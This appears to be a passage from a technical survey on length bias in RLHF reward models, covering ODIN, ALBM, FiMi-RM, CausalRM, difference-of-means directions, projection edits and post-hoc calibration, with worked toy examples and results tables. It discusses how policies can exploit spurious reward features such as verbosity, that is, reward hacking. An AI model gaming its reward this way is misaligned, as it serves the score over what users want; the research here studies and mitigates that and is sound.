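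In their experiments, GPT-4 answered 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions and then judged these answers against its normal ones. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information. The tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons, whereas a judge that rewarded length itself would have favored them. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be detailed won 66% of the time, and those it wrote to be concise won 16%.

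The human evaluators, 25 people who work with language models, had similar preferences. They chose the detailed answers in 62% of comparisons and the concise ones in 11%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the normal answers with ones in the same length range as the answer under test, the figures changed to 56% and 30%. Matching the lengths therefore reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

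When GPT-4 had to keep its answers within a set word range, its win rate rose from 21% for answers of up to 200 words to 71% for 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67% for 800 to 1,000 words. Hu and colleagues attributed the decline to lower desirability, such as less consistency.

They also scored the concise, normal and detailed answers with ten common reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. FsfairX, for example, averaged 2.7 for detailed answers, 1.8 for normal ones and −1.4 for concise ones. A length shortcut would produce this pattern, but a sound reward model should also produce it if the detailed answers are better. The entropy measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it also rises with length in these data.

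Whether a weight on length is spurious therefore depends on what the extra words contain and what the user wanted. For their math problems, Fein and colleagues ask only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that verbosity alone never puts a wrong solution ahead of a right one. They do not ask a reward model to ignore length altogether. Scoring a 477-word solution to a school problem somewhat below a 171-word one seems reasonable, but scoring it below a wrong solution does not. Open-ended questions have no equally clear standard, which Fein and colleagues name as a limit of their work.

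### From contrast pairs to a direction

Fein and colleagues use the difference of means to find the direction in the embedding. In an earlier comparison, this method was the best at detecting concepts in a language model's hidden states. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect contrast pairs, in which one answer has the attribute and the other lacks it. For length, these are the verbose and the concise correct solutions to the same math problem.
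2. Run the reward model on each prompt and answer, and record the embedding at the last real token.
3. Average the embeddings of the answers with the attribute, average those of the answers without it, and subtract: Δ = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).
4. Divide by the norm ‖Δ‖, the size of the vector, to get the unit vector p = Δ/‖Δ‖.

With matched pairs, step 3 cancels whatever the two answers share, including the question, the topic and the correctness of the solution, and leaves what regularly differs between them. In the toy example from the first section, where an embedding has the coordinates (quality, length), the two correct answers are A at (1, 0) and C at (1, 3). Their difference is (0, 3), which gives the pure length direction (0, 1). If a researcher instead compared the long wrong answer B, at (0, 3), with the short correct answer A, the difference would be (−1, 3), and the supposed length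 direction would also point away from quality.

Other attributes need different pairs of answers. For hedging, Fein and colleagues use the same answer with and without an expression of doubt. For agreement, the prompt contains the user's suggestion, and one answer repeats it while the other gives a different option. These two answers also differ in content, so it is harder to say what the direction represents.

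It is hard to verify that two answers to an open-ended prompt are equally good. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 293 prompts and contrasted the two longest with the two shortest. These answers share a prompt but may differ in quality. If the longest answers are usually the most informative, the resulting direction will reflect informativeness as well as length.

In many language models, a final layer normalization rescales each embedding by its own spread just before the reward head. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analyzing reward models, gives the score as the head's weights times the normalized vector. If a researcher records the vector before normalization, the arithmetic is not exact because the score is not exactly linear in that vector. Moving the same distance along p then changes the reward by different amounts for different answers.

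### Which directions the reward head uses

Much of the information in an embedding has no effect on the reward. Suppose a probe, a simple linear model fitted to the embeddings, detects perfectly whether an answer is in French. If the reward head w is at right angles to the probe's direction p, so that w·p = 0, moving an answer's embedding along p leaves its reward unchanged. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this fact to split a reward into contributions from individual features. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A feature with direction d changes the reward by w·d per unit of activation, so a feature with a positive product raises the reward whenever it is active.

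For a difference-of-means direction, the head's weight w·p is the difference in average reward between the two groups of answers, w·Δ, divided by ‖Δ‖. If the verbose and concise solutions receive the same average reward, this weight is zero, even if the two are easy to tell apart. The direction therefore reveals no preference that the scores of the same answers would not have shown, but it does give a place in the embedding to intervene.

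Researchers often report the cosine of the angle between w and p, which is w·p divided by the norm of w. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the head does not use the direction. The effect on a comparison also depends on how far apart the two answers are along p, so a small cosine can matter if that distance is large.

*HARVE* selects its pairs differently to find directions that the head does reward. For each type of flaw, Liu and colleagues keep only the pairs that the reward model misranks, scoring the hacked answer above the good one. They add up the differences h_hacked − h_good over these pairs and normalize the result. Across the eight reward models, the resulting direction's cosine with the reward head averaged −0.05 when they used all the training pairs and +0.24 when they used only the misranked ones. They take the increase as a sign that the misranked pairs better isolate what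 the reward model rewards.

However, selecting only fooled pairs guarantees a positive cosine. A pair counts as fooled exactly when w·(h_hacked − h_good) is positive, so the sum of these differences must also have a positive dot product with w. In the toy example, the head is w = (2, 1), and the wrong answer B is compared with each of the correct answers A and C. The average difference over both pairs is (−1, 1.5), and its cosine with the head is −0.12. Only the pair B and A is fooled, with a difference of (−1, 3) and a cosine of +0.14. The head is the same in both calculations, so the change of sign comes from the selection and does not reveal a new feature.

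The samples are also small. On average, 9 of about 20 training pairs per type of flaw fooled the model, and sometimes only three did. For the largest model, InternLM2-reward-20B, using only the three pairs that fooled it changed the cosine from −0.50 to +0.32 for answers with added legal jargon. A direction from three pairs may mostly reflect peculiarities of those texts. The clearest case is GRM-Llama-3.2-3B on answers without hedges, where all 20 pairs fooled the model, so the selection removed nothing and the cosine was 0.33 with or without it.

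The selected directions capture something general, because removing them from the head improved accuracy on new pairs with the same flaws. But they combine more than one attribute. The hacked answers are worse than the good ones and also differ in style, so the average difference reflects both quality and style.

### Whether one direction is enough

The difference of means always yields one direction, even if the embedding encodes the attribute along several. Fein and colleagues checked for this with iterative nullspace projection, a 2020 method for removing an attribute from embeddings. They fitted a logistic regression to separate the embeddings of verbose and concise solutions, then removed each embedding's component along the classifier's direction. They then fitted a new classifier to what was left. If the new classifier does no better than chance, a single direction held all the information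 about verbosity that a linear model could use.

They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random verbose solution higher than a random concise one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| | Before removal | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 |
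| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |

In AllenAI-Llama-8B, one direction holds nearly all the information about length. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a classifier can still tell verbose from concise solutions fairly well after one direction is removed, which suggests that this smaller model encodes length along more than one direction. This may be because several cues accompany verbosity, such as the number of steps and a habit of restating the question. A classifier relies most on the cleanest cue, so removing its direction leaves the noisier ones in place. For hedging, removing a single direction lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.56 in all five reward models.

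DeBERTa had the strongest preference for verbose solutions, but its embedding separates them from concise ones least well. The four newer models separate the two almost perfectly but do not favor the verbose ones. How easily a probe can detect length is therefore a poor guide to how much the head rewards it. The AUC of 0.770 after the removal shows that Skywork-Qwen-0.6B still represents length, but its head may not give length any weight. The method removes a classifier's direction, which may not match the difference of means.

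### A direction built from length that barely tracks it

Even a direction built by comparing long and short answers may represent more than length. Liu and colleagues took good answers from outside the types of flaw they were correcting and subtracted the average embedding of the shortest quarter from that of the longest quarter. They call the result a style direction because long answers also tend to be more elaborate and confident and to use a richer vocabulary. It overlapped with the directions from the fooled pairs (average cosine 0.40).

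Liu and colleagues then tested whether the style direction measured length. Across pairs of good and hacked answers, they correlated the difference in position along the direction with the difference in token count. The correlation averaged 0.20 across the eight reward models and ranged from 0.03 to 0.39. They conclude that the direction captures style and elaboration more than length.

The design of the pairs makes a low correlation likely in any case, because the hacked answers were meant to match the good ones in length and were only 8 tokens longer on average. A direction that tracked length well between 100 and 500 words could show little correlation with differences this small. Some of the detailed results fit this explanation. In Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, the correlation was 0.74 for answers with made-up sources, which were 44 tokens longer on average, and −0.02 for answers without hedges,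 where 85% of the pairs differed by at most five tokens. But in GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation was also about zero for a type of flaw that added 28 tokens, so small differences in length are probably not the whole explanation.

The style direction has the same problem as a pooled correlation. The longest and shortest quarters contain answers to different legal questions, so their difference may reflect which questions call for long answers. The AlpacaEval contrast in Fein and colleagues avoids this by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. A fairer test of whether length has its own direction would be to build a direction from such pairs and check whether it follows token count across answers of widely different lengths.

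## Training a separate head for length

Researchers can train a reward model to keep length separate from the start, instead of searching the finished model for a length direction. They give the model two outputs, one meant for length and one for everything else, and drop the length output before training a policy.

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng et al., 2023) trained two networks, one of them to capture length bias. The main expert was a language model with 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert had 560 million and a higher learning rate, because small, fast-learning networks tend to pick up simple patterns such as length. Random noise in its input also blurred the meaning of the words. Training fitted the product of the two experts' outputs to human preferences, a method called "product of experts". PPO then used only the main expert.

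This method doesn't measure length, so the bias-only expert isn't guaranteed to learn the length bias. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 in one model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 and from 0.18 to 0.14 in two others. The bias-only expert also seems to have learned more than length. With models of 7.1 billion parameters, it ranked 66.7% of pairs correctly and the main expert 67.5%, while always picking the longer answer gets about 58% on similar data. Dropping the bias-only expert may therefore discard some information about quality. The method still helped in PPO. When training started from a model called Alpaca, answers grew 34% longer with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the main expert. Human judges gave the policy trained with the main expert a 57% win rate over the one trained with the ordinary reward model, counting ties as half a win.

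### ODIN's two heads and three losses

*ODIN* replaces the second network with a second linear head on the same embedding, and uses token counts to train it. The quality head has weights W_Q and the length head has weights W_L, both written as rows. Their scores for an answer with embedding h are

r_Q = W_Q h and r_L = W_L h

The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores:

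L_rank = −log σ([r_Q(x, y_w) + r_L(x, y_w)] − [r_Q(x, y_l) + r_L(x, y_l)])

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. Because r_Q + r_L equals (W_Q + W_L)h, this loss depends only on the sum of the two weight vectors. For example, the toy head (2, 1) from the first section could split into (2, 0) and (0, 1) or into (1, 1) and (1, 0) with the same loss. Two more losses determine the split.

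The length loss is

L_len(x, y) = |ρ(r_Q(x, y), len(y))| − ρ(r_L(x, y), len(y))

where len(y) is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is the Pearson correlation, the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Training computes ρ over the answers in each batch. The first term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, and the second pushes the length head's towards 1. At the minimum of −1, r_L is an exact linear function of length, so r_Q is uncorrelated with r_L too.

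The orthogonality loss is the absolute dot product of the two weight vectors:

L_orth = |W_Q W_Lᵀ|

where ᵀ turns a row into a column. The full objective, averaged over the training pairs, is

L = L_rank + λ_L L_len(x, y_w) + λ_L L_len(x, y_l) + λ_O L_orth

The constants λ_L and λ_O set the strength of the two added losses, and the main experiments use 1 for both.

A quality head with all its weights at zero would have no correlation with length and no overlap with W_L, but it would be useless. ODIN guards against this with weight normalization, a 2016 technique that represents the direction of a weight vector separately from its size.

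After training, the researchers discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the policy's reward. If the toy head splits into (2, 0) and (0, 1), both correct answers score 2 and both wrong ones score 0, whatever their length.

### Orthogonal weights do not make scores uncorrelated

Two heads can point in perpendicular directions and still give correlated scores, because the embeddings themselves may vary along both directions together. The covariance of the two scores is

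cov(r_Q, r_L) = W_Q Σ W_Lᵀ

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. Orthogonality makes W_Q W_Lᵀ zero. That guarantees zero covariance for every such pair of heads only if all the coordinates have the same variance and none of them vary together.

In the toy training data from the first section, with 66 pairs of C over D and 34 of A over B, two heads with orthogonal weights still give correlated scores. Across these 200 answers, quality has a variance of 0.25, length has a variance of 2.25, and their covariance is 0.24. If W_Q = (1, 0) and W_L = (0, 1), the dot product of the weights is 0, but the scores have a covariance of 0.24 and a correlation of 0.32. The quality head gives length zero weight, but its score still correlates with length because the better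 answers in these data are often longer.

Making the scores uncorrelated requires W_Q = (1, −0.107), which is no longer orthogonal to W_L. The short correct answer now scores 1 and the long correct answer scores 0.68. The head overcorrects here, because it penalizes length to remove a correlation that was not a fault.

ODIN addresses the conflict in two ways. It trains the whole network, so the embeddings can change until the two directions no longer vary together. It also computes the length loss separately for chosen and rejected answers. In the toy data, quality is constant within each group, so it has no covariance with length there and the head (1, 0) incurs no penalty. In real data, quality varies within each group, and if the better answers are also longer, the loss still penalizes the head for scoring them higher.

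The orthogonality loss is useful mainly as a supplement, because the dot product of the weights doesn't have the noise of a correlation estimated from a batch. With 128 answers, a true correlation of zero typically comes out about 0.09 too high or too low.

### What changed in the reward model

The researchers started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and trained all its weights on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant.

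| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN, length loss only | ODIN, both added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation with length | 0.422 | −0.04 | 0.008 |
| Validation accuracy | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

Kendall's correlation is the share of answer pairs that reward and length put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.422 means that the two orders match for 71% of pairs, and 0.008 means that they match for 50.4%. By this measure the quality head has almost no preference for length, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. Most of the drop in correlation came from the length loss.

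The results are much less favorable when accuracy is split by whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer. The accuracy gap between the two groups shrank only from 47.5 points to 37, and the quality head still did worse than chance when people chose the shorter answer. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of test pairs, these figures imply that the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A model that was right 70% of the time in both groups would score the longer answer higher in only 56% of pairs.

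The two results can coexist because the correlation is pooled across prompts, while each test pair contains two answers to the same prompt. The network can lower the pooled correlation by giving lower scores to all answers on prompts that tend to get long ones, which changes neither the ranking loss nor the order of the answers to any one prompt. The published figures do not show whether this happened. Another explanation is that the pairs with a shorter chosen answer are harder or have more labeling errors, in which case part of the gap would come from the test data rather than the reward model. A within-prompt correlation, or pairs that differ only in length, would help distinguish these explanations.

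### Policies at equal length

AI judges often favor long answers, so *ODIN* compares policies whose answers have the same average length. The researchers trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each sampled answer's reward with the reward for the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. They varied the training settings to get policies with a range of average answer lengths. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the starting model's answers, judging each pair in both orders. The win score was 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/300, and the best score at each length formed a frontier.

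At average lengths of 210 tokens or more (the starting model averaged 220), ODIN's frontier was above the ordinary reward model's for both algorithms. The search for the ordinary reward model was larger and included runs that capped extreme rewards or penalized length, so ODIN's lead probably doesn't come from more attempts.

The length penalty subtracts α · len(y) from the reward during policy training, where α is a constant that the researchers tune. It improved on the ordinary reward, but less than ODIN did. They say this is partly because a linear penalty can remove only a linear relation with length, whereas ODIN's training also removed the rank correlations. They also note that the relation between reward and length can shift as the policy's answers change, so no single α suits all of training. The same shift could affect ODIN, because it learns to decorrelate reward from length using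 answers in the preference data.

Eight college students also compared ODIN's policies with length-penalty policies of about the same average length. They preferred ODIN's in every comparison, more clearly at greater lengths. Each comparison used only 60 prompts, with at least three ratings each, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. The rating guidelines included brevity as a criterion, but matching the average lengths limits how much that could favor either side.

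Lamparth and colleagues point out that the experiments never compare an ODIN policy directly with one trained on the uncorrected reward. The frontiers show each policy's score against the starting model, and the only head-to-head comparison is between ODIN and the length penalty. On standard benchmarks, the ODIN and uncorrected policies hardly differed. At 230 tokens, the ODIN policy scored 34.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the uncorrected one scored 33.9%.

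### ODIN on other data

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, retrained ODIN on WebGPT. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* retrained it on rm-static, part of Anthropic's human preference data, using two newer language models. The table shows accuracy when people chose the longer answer, then when they chose the shorter one.

| Data and language model | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
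|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B (original test) | 86.8% / 39.3% | 82.4% / 45.4% |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-7B | 80.6% / 35.8% | 54.9% / 61.0% |
| rm-static, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% / 56.9% | 78.6% / 59.5% |
| rm-static, Gemma2-9B | 80.9% / 47.6% | 76.8% / 56.7% |

ODIN narrowed but did not close the gap on rm-static, and overall accuracy did not fall. With the same losses and language model, it reversed the gap on WebGPT, and overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.9%. Bu and colleagues consider this an overcorrection, probably rightly, because some WebGPT questions call for detailed answers, and a reward that ignores length misses part of what people wanted.

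The decorrelation also carried over only partly to new data. For the ODIN model trained on WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was −0.07 on WebGPT, 0.10 on Stack and 0.23 on rm-static. The ordinary model's correlations on Stack and rm-static were higher, at 0.36 and 0.66. With the larger Vicuna-13B, ODIN lowered the WebGPT correlation only from 0.27 to 0.23 and reduced accuracy by nearly 5 points.

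The results for policies are mixed. After PPO on WebGPT, GPT-4o preferred the ODIN policy's answer in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 31%, and rated the rest as ties. Lamparth and colleagues note that this test compared the policies at a fixed training step, not at equal length. ODIN's answers averaged 206 tokens and the ordinary policy's averaged 261, so if GPT-4o favors longer answers, the comparison understates ODIN's quality.

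On rm-static, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers. GPT-4 then compared the picks with the starting model's answers, and the researchers statistically corrected the win rates for length. ODIN raised the corrected win rate from 68.3% to 71.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 62.9% to 63.5% with Gemma2-9B.

### Keeping length where the prompt calls for it

Bu and colleagues proposed a remedy for overcorrection called ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation). It trains ODIN's two heads with the same length and orthogonality losses, plus a separate ranking loss for each head, but keeps the length head during policy training. A third head reads the prompt and sets the weight on length:

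r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + g(x) · r_L(x, y)

A prompt that asks for a full explanation should get a large g(x), and one that asks for a date should get a small one.

On WebGPT, ALBM was right in 63.2% of pairs, slightly more than the ordinary reward model. The policy trained against it with PPO won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%. Its answers averaged 228 tokens. With two other language models, however, ALBM was 0.3 and 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model, though still much more accurate than ODIN.

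ALBM's correlation with length on WebGPT was −0.02, closer to zero than ODIN's. But ALBM was right in 69.5% of the pairs where people chose the longer answer and 53.5% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. This is another case of a large accuracy gap despite a pooled correlation near zero.

g(x) learns from the same preferences as the rest of the reward model, so it can't easily distinguish a prompt that needs detail from one where the raters merely liked long answers. Bu and colleagues compared how much the reward models relied on length in four online forums with how strongly people's ratings there rose with length. ALBM matched the human pattern more closely than ODIN, which shows that ALBM reproduces people's preferences about length, including any that are mistaken. A policy could still exploit length on prompts where g(x) is large.

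### Fitting a curve for length

ODIN's length loss uses a linear correlation, which can be zero even when reward depends on length. If reward rises up to a moderate length and then falls by the same amount, the rise and fall cancel out. FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (ACL, July 2026), therefore first learns the shape of the relationship between length and reward.

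FiMi-RM keeps a single reward head and puts the length component in a small separate network. Training has three stages.

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including whatever preference for length it picks up.
2. Train the small network to predict the reward from the token count alone, by maximizing the correlation between its output r̂ and the reward r.
3. Train the reward model on L_rank + |ρ(r, r̂)|, where L_rank is now the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on r, so that its score stops following the fitted curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network, so the curve keeps up with the changing reward.

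The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

FiMi-RM's accuracy was much more even across the two groups of test pairs than ODIN's. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was right in 73.6% of the pairs where people chose the longer answer and 65.7% of the others. With Gemma2-9B, the figures were 69.1% and 66.4%. Overall accuracy stayed within half a point of ODIN's. In the best-of-eight test, its length-corrected win rates were 72.6% and 66.7%, 1.2 and 3.2 points above ODIN's. The researchers did not test it with PPO, which could push answers to lengths where the fitted curve has little data. They also question whether zero correlation is the right target, since people often want more detail and sometimes ask for it.

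*CoLD* (2025) combines two length corrections for process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. A learned network estimates the part of the score that comes from wordy style. Because the network's estimates can become unstable for very long steps, *CoLD* also applies a fixed penalty per unit of length.

### Dividing the embedding without a length label

CausalRM, like the product of experts, is meant to separate the shortcut without naming it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) describes this reward model, which maps the embedding h to two shorter vectors. The causal part, z_c, has 128 numbers and should hold what matters for the reward. The non-causal part, z_n, has 512 and should hold the rest, such as length and style. A linear reward head takes only z_c as input.

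Several losses control how the network divides h into z_c and z_n. A ranking loss trains z_c to predict people's choices, and a penalty limits how much information each part can carry. A decoder is trained to rebuild h from both parts, which discourages the network from discarding information. An adversarial head is trained to predict people's choices from z_n. Training reverses the sign of this head's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, so the network learns to remove from z_n whatever helps the head predict those choices.

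On math problems, CausalRM ranked 70.1% of test pairs correctly on the kinds of problem it had trained on and 85.6% on five other problem sets. An ordinary reward model ranked 67.9% and 83.0% correctly. A policy trained with PPO against CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems of the kinds used in training, compared with 67.8% for a policy trained against the ordinary model.

Yang and colleagues used ODIN as a baseline when they tested reward models, but not when they tested policies. It ranked 68.8% and 83.2% of the math pairs correctly. They also grouped the chosen solutions by length. The standard deviation of the average reward across groups was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, on a normalized scale. ODIN may be poorly suited to these data, because the other baseline reward models gave long solutions lower scores. ODIN's length loss forces the length head's output to rise with length, which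 conflicts with the ranking loss if people or answer checks favor short solutions.

It is less clear why CausalRM should ignore length. When people tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the ranking loss tends to put length into z_c and the adversarial head tends to push it out of z_n. No term in the objective distinguishes features people care about from features that merely correlate with them. The paper proves that the reward-relevant part is recoverable under conditions that include assumptions about how the data vary. Its length test covers only math, so it doesn't show how CausalRM handles a strong preference for long answers in conversation.

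### The label and the new training run

Training ODIN's second head requires a measure of the shortcut in every training answer. Length is easy to obtain by counting tokens, but a token count does not distinguish useful detail from padding, so the head learns length rather than verbosity.

Shortcuts other than length need a label from another source. Yang and colleagues tested ODIN on what they call sycophancy, using the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:" as the shortcut. They added it to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. The ordinary reward model was 59.2% accurate, ODIN was 66.7% and CausalRM was 70.6%. A program can label this phrase by matching text, but to label agreement at the expense of accuracy, someone has to know what the user believes and whether it is true.

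All of these methods also need preference data and a new training run. They add little computation for someone who is already training a reward model. CausalRM took 6.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary reward model. But a developer who downloads a finished reward model may not have the data it was trained on, and may have to edit the embedding or the head instead.

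## Projecting out the direction after training

A developer who has identified a spurious direction in a trained reward model can correct the model's scores without further training. The usual method is projection, which subtracts from each embedding the part that lies along the direction before the reward head computes the score. Projection requires the model's weights and a few hundred contrast pairs, but not the original preference data.

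### Editing the embedding or the head

For a unit vector p, projection replaces the embedding h by

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

where α is the strength of the edit. At α = 1 it removes the whole component along p, and at α = 0.5 it removes half. The old head gives the new embedding the score

w·h′ = w·h − α(p·h)(w·p) = (w − α(w·p)p)·h

The last expression is the score that a new head, w′ = w − α(w·p)p, gives the original embedding. Editing the head once therefore gives the same scores as editing every embedding, but only if no normalization layer sits between the edited vector and the head. Fein and colleagues describe the edit as a change to the embedding. Liu and colleagues instead change the head in *HARVE*, which adds no computation when the model scores answers.

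The new head's weight on the direction is w′·p = (1 − α)(w·p), which is zero at α = 1 and changes sign when α > 1. The formula holds whether the head rewards or penalizes length. If the head penalizes length, projection raises the scores of long answers.

If p comes from a difference of means Δ, full projection also makes the average rewards of answers with and without the attribute exactly equal on the contrast data, because Δ is a multiple of p and so w′·Δ = 0. This holds whatever else differs between the two groups. Individual pairs can still have different scores, and the averages can differ on new data.

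To remove several directions, the edit subtracts α(p_k·h)p_k for each direction p_k. The directions must be perpendicular to each other, or the edit subtracts their shared part more than once. With two identical directions and α = 1, for example, it would reverse the head's weight along that direction instead of removing it. Fein and colleagues avoid this with the Gram-Schmidt method, which subtracts from each new direction its components along the earlier ones. *HARVE* uses singular value decomposition, which gives different perpendicular directions but the same projection.

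### Clean and contaminated directions in the toy example

The toy reward head from the first section is w = (2, 1), with coordinates for quality and length. Projecting out the clean length direction, (0, 1), gives the head (2, 0). Both correct answers now score higher than both wrong ones.

Suppose instead that a researcher contrasts long answers with short ones without matching their quality, and the long ones are usually better. The resulting direction might be (0.6, 0.8). The head's weight on this direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so full projection gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

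| Answer | Original head (2, 1) | Clean direction, α = 1 | Contaminated direction, α = 1 | Contaminated direction, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct and short | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| B, wrong and long | 3 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| C, correct and long | 5 | 2 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| D, wrong and short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Projecting out the contaminated direction leaves the correct long answer C with a lower score than the wrong short answer D. This is overcorrection, because the projection turns the reward for length into a penalty and removes more than half of the weight on quality.

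Projecting at half strength (α = 0.5) works better here. The head becomes (1.4, 0.2), and both correct answers again score higher than both wrong ones. Any α between 0.33 and 1.67 achieves this with the clean direction, but with the contaminated one α must be between 0.28 and 0.83, so full projection (α = 1) removes too much.

Computing the direction from C and D alone gives (1, 3)/√10, and projecting it out gives the head (1.5, −0.5), which scores both answers at 0. Full projection always gives the same average score to the two groups that defined the direction, even if one contains correct answers and the other wrong ones.

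### Length correction on math problems

Fein and colleagues projected out the difference between verbose and concise correct solutions to GSM8K problems, with α = 1. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after the projection.

| | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
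| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the gap between concise and verbose solutions shrank from 25 points to 6, and accuracy on concise solutions did not fall. The two Skywork-Qwen models improved in the same way. The gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant.

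The projection worked as intended, even though DeBERTa lost 37 points on verbose solutions. Without length as a cue, the model did slightly worse than chance on both kinds of solution, because it had never been able to judge mathematics and removing a shortcut doesn't add that ability.

The same small language model wrote the verbose solutions in both the contrast pairs and the test, so the direction also includes any other changes the model regularly made, such as new mistakes. Projecting out the direction therefore cancels any penalty for those changes too, and the test can't distinguish this effect from a correction for length.

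RewardBench 2 is a broader check because its prompts go well beyond school math. Projecting out the length direction lowered mean accuracy there from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9, while the other three models changed by less than a point. Fein and colleagues counted an edit as harmless if they could rule out a loss of 5 points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five reward models on the leaderboard, but the measured losses were much smaller.

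Projecting out the math direction also changed how rewards varied with length on RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so a direction derived from one kind of problem also affected rewards on very different text. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 because the projection removed a penalty on verbose answers. Judged by the pooled correlation alone, the edit would appear to have made this model worse.

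### Picking the best of 64 answers

Fein and colleagues also tested the length projection in best-of-N sampling, with 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems. They found the direction using other problems. The average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of selected solutions that were correct rose, on average across the five reward models, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

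Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four each changed by at most 0.2 points, with an average change of about zero. They had little to gain because their rewards hardly varied with length among ordinary solutions to the same problem. The large improvements on verbose solutions therefore apply to answers that are rare in this setting. They could still matter for a policy that learns to write much longer or shorter answers than it did at first.

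For open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, the researchers projected out the directions built from each prompt's longest and shortest answers. They then compared the answers that the corrected and uncorrected reward models selected, using an AI judge's win rate adjusted for length. The corrected model's win rate was 54.4% for DeBERTa, between 51.5% and 51.8% for the three Skywork models, and 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which is a statistically significant loss. This loss may have occurred because the longest and shortest answers were not matched for quality, so the direction could also capture quality.

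### Correcting the scores instead

Projection requires access to the reward model's embeddings or head, but Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, use only the scores and lengths of a large batch of answers. They assume that each reward is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus for an answer, they fit a line to the scores of answers of similar length, weighting the closest most heavily, and take its value at that answer's length. They then subtract this value from the answer's score to get the corrected reward. The method takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor, and it raised the RewardBench score by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

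The estimate is correct only if true quality does not vary with length on average. If longer answers really are better, the regression includes their advantage in the estimated bonus, and subtracting the bonus removes that advantage from the reward.

Pooling answers to different prompts causes a further problem. In the earlier example of three definitions and three essays, the score falls by 0.2 per extra 50 words within each prompt, but a straight line fitted to all six points rises by 0.35 per 50 words. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but the score then falls by 0.55 per extra 50 words within each prompt. A local regression can fit a curve, but it also doesn't account for which answers belong to which prompt.

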